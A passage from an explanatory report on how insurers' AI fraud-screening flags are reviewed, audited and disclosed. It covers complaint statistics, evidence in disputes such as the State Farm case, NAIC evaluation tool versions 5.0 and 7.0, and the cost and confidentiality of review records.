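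Complaints and appeals bring in people from outside the insurer. In a hypothetical set of 100 refusals for fraud, 20 are wrong. Ten customers complain, and the six who were wrongly refused all win. The insurer would see that 60% of complaints succeeded, or that complaints overturned 6% of refusals. The true error rate is 20%, but 14 of the wrongly refused customers never complained. An insurer could also reduce reversals either by making better decisions or by making it harder to complain. The checklist in version 5.0 asks how insurers identify, track and address complaints that result from AI, but customers often don't know that a model flagged them, so the insurer has to link each complaint to the flag.

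These checks are most useful when their results conflict. If a team overrides 70% of flags and passes its planted tests, but customers win most of their complaints, someone should read the complaint files to find what the tests missed. Perhaps the letters never told customers what the insurer suspected, so customers supplied the decisive fact only when they complained.

### Proof in a dispute

In a dispute over one claim, the case file matters most, because the homeowner wants to know why this insurer decided that she lied. A good team average doesn't explain that decision, and Shah's 95% score on a planted test doesn't help if Shah spent twelve seconds on the homeowner's receipt.

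A lawsuit about a pattern requires the aggregate records. When the State Farm case reached discovery, the stage at which each side can demand evidence from the other, nobody seemed sure that the screening tools at issue existed. An up-to-date inventory like the one in Exhibit A would have settled that question at the start.

Plaintiffs don't automatically get discovery into fraud software, though, and the court later refused to compel State Farm to disclose more. A plaintiff who can't identify the tool that affected her may struggle to get the documents that identify it. This is one reason for insurers to tell customers from the start which specific mismatch led to a refusal.

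Keeping good records can hurt an insurer, because a log in which reviewers confirmed 95% of flags could become the plaintiffs' best evidence. Some managers may conclude that it's safer not to measure. But an insurer without a log has little to show a regulator or court that asks whether its people really decide, as Uber found. It also loses the chance to discover the problem before its customers do.

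### Burden and confidentiality

Insurers have objected to the Supplement since its early drafts. *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, December 2025) reported heavy criticism from trade groups. The American Council of Life Insurers accepted that regulators need to understand how companies use AI. In its letter, *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025), the council asked for a targeted, streamlined tool that protects confidentiality.

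Regulators have partly addressed the complaint about burden. Under version 5.0, examiners should limit the questions to the scope of their inquiry and may accept answers the insurer has already given another state. An insurer can offer its existing inventory in place of Exhibit A and send only the relevant pages of a long policy.

Version 7.0 goes further. Legal 500 reports that it removes the request for a detailed list of experts from the Exhibit B checklist and limits Exhibit D to the data in high-risk models. The working group also dropped a question about testing for "proxy relationships", which industry groups had opposed. A proxy is a neutral-looking factor that stands in for a protected one, as a postcode can for race. The change saves insurers some work but removes a direct question about the kind of harm the State Farm plaintiffs allege.

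The working group refused other requests. It let the regulator decide whether to exclude simpler models, and it kept questions about staff who use AI without permission. It also did not limit "adverse consumer impact" to outcomes that break the rules, so the industry fears that examiners will ask about lawful decisions such as non-renewals. The wider definition is better for fraud screening. An insurer may break no rule when an honest customer waits eight weeks for her money, but an examiner should still be able to ask how often this happens.

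The objection about burden is also weaker for records of human review than for an inventory of every office tool. Suppose writing a good file takes 15 minutes longer than recording a score and a click. At £60 an hour, doing this for all 2,780 flagged claims would cost about £41,700, or 42p for each of the 100,000 claims the insurer receives. The lost time is more serious, because a reviewer who has an hour for each file and spends a quarter of it typing may skip the phone call that would have cleared the customer. An insurer can limit this by requiring the full record only for adverse decisions and long investigations. A flag that the reviewer clears in five minutes needs only a line on what she checked and why she was satisfied.

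Confidentiality is harder to settle because it depends on each state's law. Version 5.0 provides for confidentiality only as far as the requesting state's authority allows, and instructs regulators to cite the statutes that protect insurers' answers. Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* warns insurers not to assume that protection is automatic. It advises them to identify the governing law, use the required forms, mark everything and control how they send it.

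Insurers have a legitimate interest in keeping the threshold and the main rules from the public, since a fraudster who learned them could keep a claim just below the threshold. But that is a poor reason to keep them from an examiner, and it doesn't justify withholding from the homeowner the two receipts that led to the refusal of her claim.

The customer also has a claim to confidentiality. A thorough file on an honest person records that she was suspected of a crime, what she said under questioning and perhaps the name of a former flatmate. If the insurer clears her, it should keep the file where an auditor can find it but the underwriter who renews her policy can't. It should also label the file as a cleared case before anyone uses it to train the next model.
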